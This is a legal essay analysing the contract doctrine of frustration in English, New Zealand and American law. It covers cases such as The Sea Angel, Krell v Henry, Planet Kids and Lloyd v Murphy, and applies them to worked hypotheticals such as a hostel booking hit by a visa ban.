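In *Edwinton Commercial Corporation v Tsavliris Russ (Worldwide Salvage & Towage) Ltd* (2007), usually called *The Sea Angel*, Lord Justice Rix in the Court of Appeal tried to give justice a definite place in the doctrine of frustration. In July 2003 a tanker carrying more than 67,000 tonnes of crude oil ran aground near Karachi and later broke in two. Tsavliris, a salvage company, hired the *Sea Angel* for up to 20 days, at $13,000 a day, to take oil off the wreck. The ship finished this work on 9 September and was then only a three-day voyage from the port where Tsavliris was to return her.

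The Karachi port authority would not let the ship leave. Her own share of the port's charges was about $16,000, but the authority wanted some $11 million, mostly as security for the cost of the pollution. Tsavliris first tried to negotiate, but this had clearly failed by mid-October. The company that had let the ship to Tsavliris went to court in Karachi and won an order for her release on 5 December. She left on 26 December, about 108 days late. Hire for the delay, at the contract rate, came to roughly $1.4 million.

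Tsavliris argued that frustration had ended the charter by 13 October, because a voyage of days now involved a delay of months. It relied on *Tatem v. Gamboa* (1939), in which a Nationalist warship seized a vessel hired for 30 days during the Spanish Civil War and held her for nearly two months. The judge released the charterers from the contract. If only the length of the delay relative to the hire period mattered, the owners of the *Sea Angel* should have lost too.

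Rix did not accept that one comparison could settle the matter. He called for a "multi-factorial approach", in which a court considers:

- the terms of the contract and its context;
- what the parties knew, expected and assumed when they made it, especially about risk, so far as a court can objectively attribute this to both of them;
- the nature of the later event;
- what the parties could reasonably calculate, after the event, about the chances of future performance.

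Radcliffe's test still applies. There must be a "break in identity" between the contract the parties contemplated and its performance in the new circumstances, and extra cost or delay is not enough.

Rix added that no court can safely apply the test without measuring the consequences against the demands of justice. Under a time charter, the hirer normally bears the risk of delay. Ending the charter because of delay moves that loss to the owner, which Rix thought only the interests of justice could warrant. In later passages that McLauchlan quotes, Rix denied that justice was an additional test and called it a "reality check". If the rules lead to a result that seems unjust, the judge should probably reconsider.

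The approach favoured the owners on these facts. The parties in Karachi could negotiate with the port or sue it, and eventually did both, whereas neither was possible with a hostile navy in the middle of a war. The trial judge had also found that unreasonable detention by a port was a risk of the salvage business. Steamship Mutual, a marine insurer, attributes the result to Tsavliris having accepted the risk of delay under its charter. Lloyd's Law Reporter's *(1) Edwinton Commercial Corporation (2) Global Tradeways Ltd v Tsavliris Russ* (2007) records that the appeal failed.

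The drawback of such a list is that its factors have no set weights, so two careful judges can consider all of them and still disagree, and an adviser cannot tell a client in advance which one will decide the case. Rix saw this danger and kept the "radically different" test to stop the doctrine from becoming a "morass of quasi-discretionary decisions". His approach is probably best understood as a guard against deciding a case on one striking fact, such as the ratio of 108 days to three.

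### Henry's £50 under each theory

*Krell v. Henry* is a useful case for comparing the theories because the written contract says so little.

Under the implied condition, the result depends on how literally a judge takes the imaginary conversation between the parties. Suppose someone had asked the two men on 20 June what would happen if the processions were cancelled. Henry would have said that the deal was off. Krell might have answered that he would keep the £25 deposit, that Henry could have the rooms on the new date, or that Henry should pay anyway because no other customer could now take them. There is no single answer that both would "of course" have given, so if the judge takes the conversation literally, Henry should pay the £50. If the judge asks instead whether the men must have bargained on the basis that there would be processions, Henry wins. Vaughan Williams's reasoning was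 close to this second approach.

Construction produces the same division for a different reason. On the letters alone, Henry promised £75 for the daytime use of some rooms on two dates, which is wide enough to cover two days without a procession. If the judge also considers the notice in the window, the price and the exclusion of the nights, the contract is for a place to watch the processions. An empty street would then make performance radically different, and Henry again owes nothing. Reid would have considered the circumstances surrounding the contract, so he could probably have reached this result. But he refused to use the building firm's covering letter even as a guide to the meaning of its contract, because it was only part of the negotiations. A strict judge might exclude the housekeeper's talk about the view on the same ground, but would find the notice in the window harder to ignore.

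A judge who asked only for a just result would have the most freedom, and would need facts that the other theories ignore. One such fact is that Krell had a second chance to sell the view in August, which counts in Henry's favour. But nobody knew of that chance on 24 June, and if the King had died there might not have been one. Sumner had warned in *Bank Line v Capel* (1919) that rights should not "hang on the chances of subsequent events". With Denning's wider power, the judge could also have made Henry pay an ordinary rent for two days, or half the balance. Loreburn's and Reid's theories don't allow this, because under both the contract either binds or has ended. Sumner's theory doesn't allow it either, because he thought the law ended the contract automatically.

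So the accepted versions of all three theories can release Henry. He loses if the judge applies the implied condition by asking what the two men would actually have said, or reads the letters without their background. Only Denning's rejected claim would give an intermediate result. The most important disagreement is in the coronation cases themselves, over whether Krell was supplying rooms or a view.

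### The childcare centre in Auckland

A New Zealand dispute shows this in a modern court. Planet Kids ran a childcare centre on land it leased from Auckland Council, which needed the site for a road. The Council began to acquire the lease compulsorily, Planet Kids objected, and they reached a settlement on 3 June 2010. The Council would pay NZ$538,000 plus tax for the loss of the business and its equipment, and would drop its claim to about $40,000 in rent. On 20 December, Planet Kids would hand over the empty premises and a signed surrender of the lease.

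Planet Kids told its staff and the parents that it was closing. On 1 October the Council awarded the $20 million contract for the roadworks. The following night an arsonist burnt the centre down. The fire automatically ended the lease under one of its clauses, and the Council refused to pay the rest of the settlement money. It argued that frustration had ended the settlement too, because Planet Kids no longer had a lease to surrender.

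The High Court and New Zealand's Court of Appeal accepted this. The appeal judges took the Council's aim to be acquiring a leasehold interest under its statutory powers. After the fire there was nothing left to acquire, so they held that the settlement had become radically different. On the other reading they considered, the Council's aim was to remove the business and use its land, in which case the fire made no difference and the Council had to pay.

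McLauchlan, a law professor at Victoria University of Wellington, criticised this decision before the final appeal was decided. He knew of no other case in which a party had escaped a contract after getting, in substance, everything it wanted from it. He regarded the signed surrender as a formality, because the Council had been able to start its tender process as soon as the parties settled. The fire might also have saved the Council demolition costs. He thought the appeal judges had focused on the missing lease, which was the kind of single-factor reasoning that Rix had rejected.

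He also applied the implied condition theory. If a bystander had asked, just before the parties signed, whether a fire would release the Council, Planet Kids would have replied that it needed finality and would not take that risk. A reasonable council that also wanted finality would hardly have insisted on being released, so the Council loses under this theory as well.

In December 2013 the Supreme Court of New Zealand reversed the decision. Its main judgment adopted the multi-factor approach and found that the common purpose of the settlement was to make certain that the lease would end, when it would end and what compensation would be due. The parties had achieved that purpose by the time of the fire. Planet Kids would suffer serious hardship if it had closed its business for nothing, while the Council would suffer none by keeping a promise it had made for good commercial reasons.

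McLauchlan had written that frustration requires substantial hardship to the party seeking release, though hardship alone is not enough. The judges did not read him as laying down a general rule, but they held that hardship is not necessary, because ending a contract may suit both sides. They added that its absence counts against the claim. This seems right, since Radcliffe's remark that hardship is not enough does not imply that every claimant must show it.

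The Council could not fairly take back what it had paid for certainty after benefiting from it, even though the certainty turned out to be unnecessary. It had paid to avoid waiting for the compulsory process, and it had used that advantage to award the roadworks contract. Its position did have some basis, because if it had waited, it would have got the land after the fire without paying Planet Kids, and the fire would have destroyed much of the value of the childcare business anyway.

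The Supreme Court held that frustration is less likely when a party gets the benefit of a contract by other means, and discussed Treitel's example of a stranded ship that floats free before the hired salvor arrives. But if the salvor has not yet left port, it is hard to see why he should earn his fee. Planet Kids had a much better claim because it had already begun to close its business in reliance on the settlement. The court declared that the settlement still bound both sides, but sent the claim for some $414,000 back to the High Court rather than ordering the Council to pay.

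## Finding the principal purpose and the basic assumption: the American test

The New Zealand judges weighed several factors together. American judges usually begin with section 265 of the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, a single sentence, and apply it part by part. A claimant must satisfy every part, so a strong case on one does not make up for a weak case on another.

### What a Restatement is and how section 265 works

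A Restatement sets out American case law as numbered rules. The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, practising lawyers and academics, publishes it with comments on each rule and illustrations, which are short example disputes with answers. The rules bind nobody until a court adopts them, but they can influence its decision. Contract law differs from state to state, and a federal court sometimes has to predict what a state's highest court would decide. In *Karl Wendt Farm Equipment Co Inc v. International Harvester Co* (1991), the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeal court applying Michigan law, included Restatements among the sources for such a prediction, along with lower state court decisions, law review articles and the majority rule in other states.

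Under section 265, a party who wants release must show four things:

1. He had a principal purpose in making the contract.
2. A later event substantially frustrated that purpose.
3. The parties contracted on the basic assumption that the event would not happen.
4. The event was not his fault.

His remaining duties then end, unless the language of the contract or the circumstances "indicate the contrary", for example because he agreed to bear the risk. Release is meant to be exceptional. The Court of Appeals of Washington (1988) quoted the Restatement's introduction to these rules, under which a promisor by default bears the risk of a contract becoming more burdensome or less desirable.

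### What changed from section 288

The first Restatement of Contracts (1932) worded the rule differently, in section 288. Both parties had to enter the contract on the basis that one of them could attain a "desired object or effect". If events then frustrated that object, or surely would, a promisor who was not at fault and was harmed by the frustration was freed from his promise.

The 1981 version now requires the frustration to be substantial and drops the separate requirement of harm, which the New Zealand judges also declined to impose in the childcare case. The shared assumption is now about the event that defeats the purpose, rather than the purpose itself. In Henry's case, a judge applying section 288 would have asked whether both men assumed that he could watch a procession, while a judge applying section 265 would ask whether they assumed that nothing would stop the procession. The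 answers will usually match, but the newer wording gives a judge a clear reason to refuse release when the purpose failed because of something ordinary, such as a fall in prices.

According to Open Casebook, the drafters took the phrase "basic assumption" from section 2-615 of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model statute that governs sales of goods in nearly every state. They chose "imprecise language" on purpose to leave judges room, because they thought this area of law was changing fast and courts were becoming more willing to release people from their contracts.

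The decisions hardly support this, at least on frustration of purpose. Weiskopf (1996), in *Frustration of Contractual Purpose*, found that American courts often approve of the doctrine in general terms and then refuse to apply it. He cited a 1960 survey by T. Ward Chapman, who found only 29 published American decisions that granted relief. Schwartz (2022), in *Frustration, the MAC Clause, and COVID-19*, wrote that successful claims were still very few.

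### How central the purpose must be

A party's specific object does not qualify as the principal purpose merely because the party would not have made the contract without it. The drafters explain in a comment that both sides must have understood the object as the whole basis of the deal, so that "without it the transaction would make little sense". The comment to the 1932 rule contained almost the same sentence.

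In *Crown IT Services v. Koval-Olsen* (2004), a New York appeal court used that sentence as the test. This is stricter than section 265 read alone, because a buyer's main purpose may be obvious to everyone and the contract may still make some sense without it.

One of the Restatement's illustrations is based on *Alfred Marks Realty v. Hotel Hermitage* (1915), which meets even the stricter wording. A hotel had agreed to pay for an advertisement in the souvenir programme of a yacht race, and the organisers cancelled the race because of the First World War. The New York judges held that the hotel did not have to pay. They reasoned that copies issued in advance of a race that never took place were not what the hotel had agreed to buy, and that a souvenir "cannot recall what has not taken place". It is hard to see why anyone would print such a programme, or advertise in it, without the race.

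Most contracts are less clear, so judges look for signs that the supplier took part in the customer's venture. In *Howard v. Nicholson* (1977), a commercial building was designed for one tenant, and the tenant went bankrupt before the work was finished. A Missouri court held that the owner did not have to pay the builder's lost profits. The builder had itself invited the tenant into the project.

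*Weyerhaeuser v. Stoneway* (1981), in Washington State, concerned a lease of strip-mining rights. The landowner had supplied studies showing that the land was rich in minerals and had promised to help obtain the permits. After the mining plan met years of public and official resistance, the court excused the mining company from some of its minimum royalties. In both cases the supplier had promoted the purpose of the contract, much as Krell did with the notice in his window.

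Wirtz (2012), in *Revolting Developments*, doubts that the other side's state of mind should matter if the claimant's own assumption was reasonable. He adds that when the parties never discussed the matter, a court often cannot reliably find out what the other side assumed.

The Missouri and Washington cases partly answer the practical objection, because a judge can see what a builder or landowner did without guessing what they thought. Wirtz's other objection leaves out the price, since a supplier cannot charge for a risk he doesn't know about.

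### Choosing the description of the purpose

A claim can succeed or fail on how the judge describes the purpose. Suppose a tenant rents a restaurant with sixty seats, and a new law permanently bans indoor dining but allows takeaway meals. If his purpose was to serve diners indoors, the law has destroyed it. If his purpose was to run a restaurant, a good part of it survives, because the kitchen can still sell food. If his purpose was to make money, it largely survives if his takeaway counter is busy, but is destroyed if he can't cover his costs. Under that last description, any tenant whose business fails has lost his purpose, whatever the cause.

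The Sixth Circuit rejected the broadest kind of description of a contract's purpose. International Harvester, a farm machinery manufacturer, had appointed the Wendt company as its dealer in Marlette, Michigan, in 1974. When the market for farm equipment collapsed, Harvester sold that part of its business to the owners of a rival, J.I. Case, who did not take over Harvester's dealers. In about 400 areas that had both a Case and a Harvester dealer, the buyers offered only one franchise, and in Marlette they did not offer it to Wendt.

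Wendt sued Harvester for breaking the dealership agreement. Harvester replied that the agreement's purpose was "mutual profitability" and that the collapse had frustrated it. The judges rejected this because, if profitability counted, every contract would have the same principal purpose and asking about it would be meaningless. They upheld the trial court's view, taken from the agreement's opening section, that the purpose was to establish Wendt as a dealer and to govern the two companies' dealings in selling and servicing the machines.

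A very narrow description causes the opposite problem, because a buyer can nearly always define his purpose so precisely that the event destroys all of it. In one Restatement illustration, a buyer orders a machine that the seller knows he intends to export to a particular country and resell there. Before delivery, the government bans its export to that country. If the buyer's purpose was to resell the machine there, it has failed completely. The Restatement instead describes his purpose as putting the machine to commercial use, and concludes that he must pay if he can reasonably dispose of it in some other way, even at some loss.

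The illustration gives no reason for preferring the wider description, although the seller knew about the narrower one. The official commentary on the Uniform Commercial Code suggests a reason. People in business regard a manufacturer's purchase of fuel or raw materials as an ordinary one on the open market, which does not depend on whether his factory keeps running. This is so even if he has told the seller that he needs the supplies for a particular customer's order. But a contract to supply a particular construction project may depend on that project going ahead.

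Weiskopf uses the highway barriers in *Chase Precast v. Paonessa* as an example of a purchase tied to a project. The Supreme Judicial Court of Massachusetts regarded section 265 as nearly identical to the Code's rule, which it had already accepted as consistent with state law. Paonessa had ordered the barriers to the highway department's specifications, and Chase knew that, by industry custom, a contractor receives the unit price only for the quantity accepted.

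The judges did not consider whether Paonessa could have taken the remaining barriers and resold them to another road builder, though concrete median barriers were widely used. The buyer in the export illustration would have had to answer that question. The difference seems to be that the exporter was buying goods to trade, while Paonessa was buying parts for one job.

Two California decisions about burnt buildings also depended on the description. In *La Cumbre Golf & Country Club v. Santa Barbara Hotel* (1928), a hotel had agreed to pay a monthly fee for more than three years so that its guests could play golf at a club. The hotel burnt down, and the court excused the remaining payments. A year later, in *San Joaquin Light & Power v. Costaloupes*, the owners of a burnt factory remained bound by their contract for electricity. The power company knew what the factory used it for, but had promised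 to deliver electricity to a piece of land whatever the use. The club had sold golf for hotel guests, and the hotel no longer had any, whereas the electricity could still be used for other purposes, though probably not many on the site of a burnt-out factory.

The golf case and *20th Century Lites v. Goodman* (1944) are also the basis of Restatement illustrations. In *20th Century Lites*, a business had leased neon signs before a wartime order banned lighting them at night. The court released the business and distinguished the electricity case, because this contract was for lighted signs and not just for the use of equipment.

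Weiskopf argues that these are really cases of impossibility. He says all four illustrations in which the customer wins, including those based on *Krell* and the yacht race, come from disputes in which the supplier could no longer provide what it had promised. He has a good point about the neon signs, since the order made it illegal to light them after dark. His argument is less convincing for the golf club, which could still open its course every morning. A judge could call the club's performance impossible only after deciding that the club had promised golf for hotel guests, which is the same question as whether the guests were the basis of the contract. Weiskopf concedes that some later decisions fit his theory only "with the benefit of a bit of massaging".

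He is right, though, that customers tend to win when the supplier's side of the bargain included the purpose. A reasonable approach, then, is to choose the narrowest description of the purpose that the contract or the supplier's conduct supports. The restaurant tenant could rely on indoor dining as the purpose if the landlord had let the premises only for a restaurant with table service, but not if the lease allowed any kind of food business.

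### How much of the purpose must be lost

The drafters say in the same comment that lower profits, or even a loss, are not enough. The frustration must be so severe that it would be unfair to count it among the risks the party accepted.

A buyer who can resell the goods often loses at this stage. In *Swift Canadian v. Banet* (1955), a buyer had agreed to take lamb pelts in Canada for its factory in Philadelphia, but a new federal regulation then kept them out of the United States. The federal judges made the buyer pay because it could still ship the pelts elsewhere: "the rest of the world was free to the buyer." The passage that Weiskopf quotes doesn't estimate what the pelts would have sold for in other countries.

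The Washington Supreme Court's *Washington State Hop Producers, Inc., Liquidation Trust v. Goschie Farms, Inc.* (1989) concerned sales of hop base, an allotment from the Department of Agriculture. For twenty years, American farmers had needed this allotment to market hops. The department released almost no new base, so growers traded existing base at high prices. In May 1985, a trust that was winding up a hop-base company invited bids. The winning growers offered between 50 and 76 cents a pound, and the trust sent out its notices of award on 21 June. Six days later, the department abolished the allotment system, effective at the end of the year. The trust had not yet transferred any base to the growers.

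The trust argued that the base still had some value. It later sold 208,192 pounds for $1,470.48, about 0.7 cents a pound, or roughly 1 per cent of what the growers had bid. Part of the base on offer was also usable for the 1985 crop, but a year's use of hop base rented for only 6 cents a pound. The court applied section 265 and released the growers.

So the loss need not be complete. The judges noted that the rooms in *Krell* had arguably kept some market value too. Schwartz nevertheless summarises the requirement as total or near-total frustration, which is much stricter than the word "substantially" suggests. A fall of 99 per cent does not show the minimum loss required. The reason for the fall probably mattered as much as its size. The growers had bought permission to sell hops, and from 1986 nobody would need permission. The exporter in the illustration had lost his best customers but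 still had a working machine.

### What counts as a basic assumption

People who make a contract assume many things, and Wirtz asks how to tell which assumptions are basic. He also asks whether the assumption that an event would not happen must always be basic if the event has made performance impracticable.

The drafters answer at least part of this in their comments on section 261, the matching rule on impracticability, which courts also use for frustration. Ordinarily, neither the continuation of existing market conditions nor the continued solvency of a party is a basic assumption. In one illustration, an employer hires someone for two years at a fixed salary, and after a year a government regulation makes the business unprofitable. The employer still owes damages if he dismisses the employee. In another, a seller who has promised to deliver a machine goes into receivership and is still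 liable for not delivering it.

As with the building firm's price in *Davis*, the parties have often made the contract partly to settle who bears such changes.

International Harvester claimed to have lost more than $2 million a day, and it had dropped from 27th to 104th in *Fortune* magazine's list of the largest American companies. It also produced evidence that it might have gone bankrupt if it had not sold the division. The Sixth Circuit majority held that even losses this severe were still a change in the market. It added that Harvester was also at fault, because its own decision to sell ended Wendt's dealership.

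Judge Ryan dissented on the company's separate defence of impracticability, which the jury had accepted. He described a sudden, nationwide and nearly total collapse, in which Harvester lost over $2 billion in four years. In his view, nothing in the Michigan cases or the Restatement showed that an economic disaster could never support the defence. He would have let the jury's verdict stand because reasonable people could disagree about whether both companies had assumed that no such collapse would happen.

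The drafters wrote "ordinarily", so Ryan was right that market changes are not excluded altogether, but the majority had the better argument about this contract. Harvester could have tried to end its agreements by consent, under their terms, and shared some of the sale price with its dealers. Excusing Harvester would have let it keep the whole price and leave the dealers Case did not want with nothing.

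The price of hop base collapsed because the government had abolished the only reason for owning it, which distinguishes the case from an ordinary change in the market. If the growers had bought a stock of hops and the price of hops had then fallen by 99 per cent, they would probably have had to pay.

The growers' bids are also evidence of what people assumed. At a rent of 6 cents a year, a price between 50 and 76 cents equaled eight to thirteen years' rent, which made sense only if the system was going to last. One bidder, Victor Belaire, offered 10.5 cents because he thought the base might become worthless, and he said everyone else in the market knew this too. The court released the growers even though the end of the system was arguably foreseeable.

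American courts do not agree on who should decide these questions. The Restatement's introduction treats them as generally questions of law for the judge. The Massachusetts court treated the main issue in the barrier case as one of fact, and Ryan disagreed with his colleagues largely about whether they could take the decision away from the jury. As in *Davis*, the answer affects how freely an appeal court can overturn the result.

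### A plea agreement in Arizona

In *State v. Williams* (2024), the Supreme Court of Arizona applied section 265 to a plea agreement. ALI's *State Supreme Courts Adopt Contracts 2d Sections* (2025) summarises the case. The defendant had seven earlier felony convictions and faced fourteen new charges. He pleaded guilty to two counts of sex trafficking and agreed to a twelve-year sentence that depended on his status as a repeat offender. The state dropped the other twelve charges and relied on only one of the earlier convictions, from 2004, for possessing or using marijuana.

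Arizona's voters then passed a law that allowed people to have minor marijuana convictions erased. The defendant had his erased and argued that his new conviction and sentence were no longer valid. An appeal court held that the purpose of the plea agreement had been frustrated, cancelled the agreement and restored all fourteen charges.

The Supreme Court agreed that he could no longer stand convicted as a repeat offender, but it did not cancel the agreement. For both sides, a principal purpose of the agreement was the twelve-year sentence. If the trial court could still lawfully impose twelve years, both would get what they had bargained for. If it imposed more or less, the side whose purpose had failed could end the agreement.

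The Supreme Court looked at the agreed number, whereas the appeal court had looked at the marijuana conviction, which was only the legal means of reaching that number. The Supreme Court's approach also differs from Lord Sumner's view that frustration ends a contract automatically, because here the disappointed party may choose to keep the bargain.

### A checklist, applied to forty hostel beds

Suppose that in January a language school agrees to pay a hostel $60,000 for 40 beds for ten weeks that summer, or $150 per bed per week. The hostel's manager suggested the dates to fit the school's summer course, and the contract allows only students on that course to use the beds. In May, before the school has paid anything, the government stops issuing student visas for the rest of the year. Of the 40 students, 36 need visas and cannot come.

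1. **Describe the purpose from the contract and from what both sides did.** "To make a profit on the course" is too broad, for the reason the judges gave in Harvester's case. "To house the students on the summer course" fits both the restriction on who may use the beds and the manager's choice of dates.
2. **Ask whether the deal would make sense without that purpose.** It would not, because nobody else may sleep there.
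3. **Measure what is left.** Four students can still come, and their beds account for $6,000 of the price, so the school has lost 90 per cent of what it was paying for. If the contract had let the school rent the other 36 beds to tourists at $110 a week, it could have recovered $39,600. Its loss would then be $14,400, or 24 per cent, and it would have to pay, like the exporter with the machine.
4. **Identify the event and ask whether both sides took it for granted that it would not happen.** They probably did assume that the government would go on issuing visas. If a cheaper school had attracted the same 36 students, the figures would be identical, but the cause would be ordinary competition and the school would owe the full price.
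5. **Check for fault and for anything that puts the risk on the claimant.** The school did nothing to cause the ban, and the contract does not mention visas.

The school would probably win, but its lawyer should warn it about the third step. The hop growers had lost about 99 per cent of the value of their purchase, and a judge who insists on near-total loss could point to the four students who still need somewhere to sleep. If the school wins, it owes nothing more, but the hostel no longer has to take those four students, so the school must make a new agreement for them.

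## Foreseeability, fault and contract terms that defeat a claim

The hostel in that example could still answer the school's claim by arguing that the school accepted the risk. A school that recruits abroad knows that governments sometimes restrict visas, yet this one promised to pay and signed a contract with no clause about visa restrictions. Judges disagree about how much weight this argument deserves.

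### The car dealer on Wilshire Boulevard

On 4 August 1941 William Murphy, an experienced car dealer, took a five-year lease of premises in Beverly Hills, California. The lease allowed him to sell and service new cars, sell petrol and sell an occasional used car. He needed the landlords' written consent to sublet or to use the premises for anything else. On 1 January 1942, a few weeks after the United States entered the war, the federal government stopped the sale of new cars. Later that month it relaxed the ban for military buyers and then for others with a high enough priority rating.

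Murphy told the landlords on 10 March how the orders had affected his business. The landlords waived the limits on use and subletting, and offered to reduce the rent if he could not run the place at a profit. He left five days later. The landlords found other tenants and sued him for unpaid rent.

Justice Traynor's opinion for the Supreme Court of California in *Lloyd v. Murphy* (1944) required a party claiming frustration to prove that the risk was not reasonably foreseeable and that what he was to receive had lost all or nearly all of its value. Traynor reasoned that the parties should have dealt with a foreseeable risk in the contract, and that if they did not, a court may infer that the party who made the promise assumed it. He wanted business people, who must plan ahead, to be able to rely on their contracts.

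Murphy failed on both points. When he signed the lease, a statute allowing the President to allocate materials for national defence was more than a year old. Car makers were converting to military production, and sales were soaring because the public expected a shortage. Traynor did not accept that a car dealer could have been unaware of this.

The lease had not lost its value either. The premises had petrol pumps and a storeroom on one of the county's main roads, and the landlords let them again soon after Murphy left. He was still selling new cars at another address, and testified, "It is just the location that I couldn't make a go". He had to pay the overdue rent with interest, less what the new tenants had paid the landlords.

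The second ground would have been enough on its own, because a tenant who may run any lawful business on a busy road in Los Angeles, or sublet to someone who will, has not lost nearly everything he was paying for. The waiver matters a good deal because without it Murphy would have had a showroom for goods that few people could buy.

Traynor's first ground is more doubtful as a general rule. The landlords could also have foreseen the risk, and they signed the same lease. Foreseeability shows that someone could have raised the subject, but not which party took the risk by staying silent. Traynor's answer was that a contract places the risks of performance on the person who promises to perform. A better reason for placing the risk on Murphy here is that he knew the car trade and the landlords presumably did not.

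### Almost anything is foreseeable

The Restatement accepts in its comments that if nobody could have foreseen an event, the parties probably assumed that it would not happen. But they may have assumed the same about an event that they could foresee, or even did foresee. They may have thought the risk too small to bargain over, and they cannot negotiate a clause for every unlikely event in a complicated deal. The comments also consider how easily the claimant could have obtained a clause, which is harder when the other side has supplied a standard form.

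Lord Denning went further in *The Eugenia* (1964). In 1956 Sovfracht, a Soviet trading company, hired a ship to carry iron and steel from Odessa to India. Egypt had nationalised the Suez Canal that July. As Munson recounts in *Ocean Tramp Tankers Corp. v. V/O Sovfracht (The Eugenia)*, Britain and France had begun to build up forces in Cyprus before the negotiations started. Both sides knew the canal might close. According to *Ocean Tramp Tankers Corporation v V/O Sovfracht (The Eugenia)*, an unsigned case note, they tried and failed to agree on a clause about it.

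Denning rejected the idea that frustration applies only to unforeseen events. He asked instead whether the parties had provided for the event. Foresight is evidence that they did, because people usually provide for dangers they foresee, but sometimes they do not.

The failed negotiations are a good argument against Traynor's inference. If each side had refused to bear the risk of closure, the contract was silent because they could not agree, and a judge who read that silence as Sovfracht's acceptance of the risk would be giving the owners a term they had failed to obtain. But both sides signed knowing that a court might have to decide, and Sovfracht had promised to pay hire with no exception for closure of the canal.

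Sovfracht lost anyway, so Denning's remarks on foresight did not decide the case. The contract barred it from sending the ship into a dangerous zone without the owners' consent, but the ship entered the canal on 31 October and was trapped there until January. Sovfracht could not rely on the ship being trapped, because its own breach had caused that. It argued that the closure would have ended the contract even if the ship had stayed outside the canal. Denning compared the whole trip by each route, starting from Genoa, where the hire began. It would have taken 138 days round the Cape of Good Hope and 108 through the canal, and the longer route would not have harmed the cargo. He held that an extra 30 days did not make the voyage radically different.

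In *The Sea Angel*, the Court of Appeal treated foreseeability as a matter of degree. Lord Justice Rix observed that most events are foreseeable to some extent, so foreseeability cannot rule out frustration by itself. The less the parties could foresee the type of event and its impact, the more it counts in favour of release. Counsel for Tsavliris, the salvage company, drew three questions from Treitel's book:

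- Could the parties foresee this kind of event?
- Could they foresee how long it would last, or how badly it would interfere?
- How likely did it look when they signed?

*Chitty on Contracts*, a textbook that Rix quoted, sets a high standard for treating an event that the parties could have foreseen, but did not, as a risk they accepted. It counts as one only if any person of ordinary intelligence would have thought it likely, or if the parties could reasonably be thought to have foreseen it as "a real possibility". The quoted phrase comes from Massachusetts, where judges also used it in the dispute over highway barriers. If the parties did foresee the event, according to *Chitty*, frustration will generally not apply unless there is evidence that they intended it to.

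The witnesses in *The Sea Angel* disagreed about how foreseeable the detention was. Tsavliris's solicitor had never encountered such circumstances. Its managing director said they "definitely" fell within the industry's risks, and at the start he had expected a solution to take about three months. Standard terms in the salvage trade also provided for port authorities refusing to let equipment leave. Rix considered the general risk highly relevant but not decisive.

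Rix also mentioned the price. The company that supplied the ship was paying $5,000 a day for it and charging Tsavliris $13,000. He thought the high rate reflected the emergencies and risks of salvage, and that those risks fell mainly on Tsavliris. A different judge might have asked whether the extra $8,000 a day partly paid the supplier for bearing some of them.

### A pandemic after SARS

Suppose a retailer signed a ten-year lease on a London shop in 2018. SARS, a disease caused by a new coronavirus, had spread to several continents in 2003, and governments planned for pandemics. But McKendrick, in *The Impact of COVID-19* (2020), wrote that before January 2020 people generally recognised the risk only in broad terms, namely that a pandemic might break out and that one was "overdue". He thought parties to contracts made before then might be able to rely on frustration.

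A landlord could use Traynor's words against the retailer, because a pandemic was foreseeable and the lease contained no clause about it. But the landlord's position was much stronger in Murphy's case, because ordinary buyers in 1941 were already acting on their expectation of a car shortage, whereas hardly any shopkeeper in 2018 was preparing for the government to close the shop.

Treitel's questions show the difference. The retailer could foresee an epidemic, but SARS had not caused months of shop closures across Britain, and few people would have thought such closures likely during any particular lease. An English judge reasoned similarly when he held that Brexit was not relevantly foreseeable in 2011. A restaurant owner in Hong Kong would find this argument harder to make, because SARS had seriously damaged trade there in 2003.

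The answer changes for a lease signed in mid-March 2020, when both sides knew of the virus and could see governments closing businesses. The tenant would almost certainly lose under Traynor's approach. Denning's approach would leave the claim open, but the tenant would need a convincing explanation for the missing clause. The retailer with the 2018 lease has to show that the closure destroyed enough of a ten-year lease and that no term put the loss on the tenant. These are probably bigger obstacles than foreseeability.

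### Clauses that allocate the risk

The clearest term names the event and its consequences. If the hostel contract had let the school cancel for a fee of $15,000 when the government stopped issuing student visas, a court would apply only that clause, as the court did with the cancellation clause in *Victoria Seats Agency v. Paget*.

Many commercial contracts contain a force majeure clause, which lists events outside the parties' control and sets out what follows from them. Businesses wrote longer and more specific clauses after 2020. LSJ's *Force majeure and frustration in 2026*, an article in an Australian legal magazine, argues that this was a mistake. Once a clause has allocated the risk of an event, frustration no longer applies to that event, but the clause usually does little more than suspend performance. It also often excludes payment, the subject of most commercial disputes. The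 article recommends drafting a general principle instead of a list of recent disasters.

This is good advice for a party who fears an event that will destroy the whole point of a contract. But most interruptions are too short to do that, and courts so rarely accept frustration that a party who gives up the right to claim it in exchange for an extension of time may not lose much.

Another common term is a promise to pay whatever happens. American lawyers call it a "hell or high water" clause, and it often appears when a finance company buys equipment a customer has chosen and hires it to the customer. The finance company supplies only the money, so it wants its instalments even if the machine breaks down or the customer no longer needs it. A shop lease could contain an equally clear promise to pay rent whether or not the tenant can use the premises. Under section 265, that wording would indicate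 that the tenant's duties continue, and an English court would probably also hold the tenant to it.

Leases more often require the tenant to pay rent "without deduction or set-off", which is weaker evidence. Such a clause stops a tenant from withholding rent over, say, a dispute about repairs, but it concerns how the tenant pays while there is a lease and does not clearly cover whether an event has ended it.

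The exceptions to a duty to pay can help show who bears the risks they leave out. In *The Sea Angel*, the contract suspended hire during some detentions by the authorities, but not the one in dispute, and had separate clauses about requisition and the loss of the ship. Rix thought these terms confirmed that the hirer bore the general risk of delay. A landlord could make the same argument against a tenant whose lease suspends the rent after a fire but not after a government closure.

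A force majeure clause that excludes rent is even stronger evidence that the parties assigned the risk of closure to the tenant. Suppose the retailer's lease excuses both sides for delay caused by an epidemic or a government order, but states that rent is still due. The landlord can say that the parties thought about closures and decided who would pay for them. The tenant can reply that the clause only protects against claims for late performance, and that they never considered a closure that would take up most of the lease. The landlord has the better argument if the shop closes for four months of a ten-year lease. The tenant's reply would be much more persuasive if the shop had to stay closed for the remaining eight years.

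The House of Lords accepted a similar reply in *Metropolitan Water Board v Dick Kerr* (1918). In July 1914 contractors agreed to build a reservoir for London's water board within six years. The contract allowed the engineer to extend the deadline for almost any cause of delay. In February 1916 the Ministry of Munitions ordered the contractors to stop work, and the authorities had much of their equipment sold. The board argued that the contract was still in force and that the contractors needed only more time.

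The clause had almost no limit, so it literally covered this delay. But the judges held that the parties had written it for the ordinary interruptions of a building job. The stoppage was likely to last so long, and conditions after the war would be so different, that any resumed work would be under a different contract, so the contractors did not have to finish the reservoir.

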